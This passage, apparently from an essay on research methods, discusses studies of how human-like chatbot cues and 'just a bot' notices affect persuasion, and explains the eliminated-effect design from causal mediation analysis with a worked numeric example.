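In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI that argued against it. The researchers randomly described the AI as an AI tool or a human expert, and separately varied whether it wrote in a human-like way. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the conversations changed beliefs whether people saw the AI as a machine or a person. This suggests that the arguments mattered more than who seemed to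 be making them. A request for a favour contains much less argument, so the chatbot's apparent humanness could matter more there. The experiment also measured beliefs, not whether people would do something that required a sacrifice.

### Blocking the perception

Researchers can also try to stop a cue from changing a perception and see whether the cue still affects behaviour. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) explain this method in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, using a survey about nominees to the US Supreme Court. People may respond differently to black and white nominees partly because they guess that the nominees belong to different parties. If the researcher tells some respondents the nominee's party, they no longer have to guess. The resulting reduction in the effect of race is called the eliminated effect.

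A notice might explain that a chatbot's friendly phrases are standard text. Suppose human-like cues raise agreement from 60% to 80% without the notice and from 60% to 68% with it. The total effect is 20 percentage points and the effect with the notice is 8, so the eliminated effect is 12.

Acharya and colleagues stress that an eliminated effect can have two sources. The notice may have blocked a perception through which the cues worked, or it may have changed how people responded to the cues, for example by making small talk seem irritating, even if the cues had never worked through that perception. The design cannot separate these possibilities, but it does not require assuming that perception scores are as good as random. If people don't believe the notice, the study measures the effect of the notice rather than the effect of the belief it was meant to create. A label like "Jessie (bot)",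 which many people did not believe, would therefore be a poor way to block the impression of a human partner.

The warning that Jamie was "just a bot" is the closest chatbot example. Among angry customers, it removed Jamie's disadvantage, which was 0.80 points in their opinion of the company. But the warning may have changed how customers reacted to Jamie as well as what they expected, and the outcome was an opinion, not a purchase.
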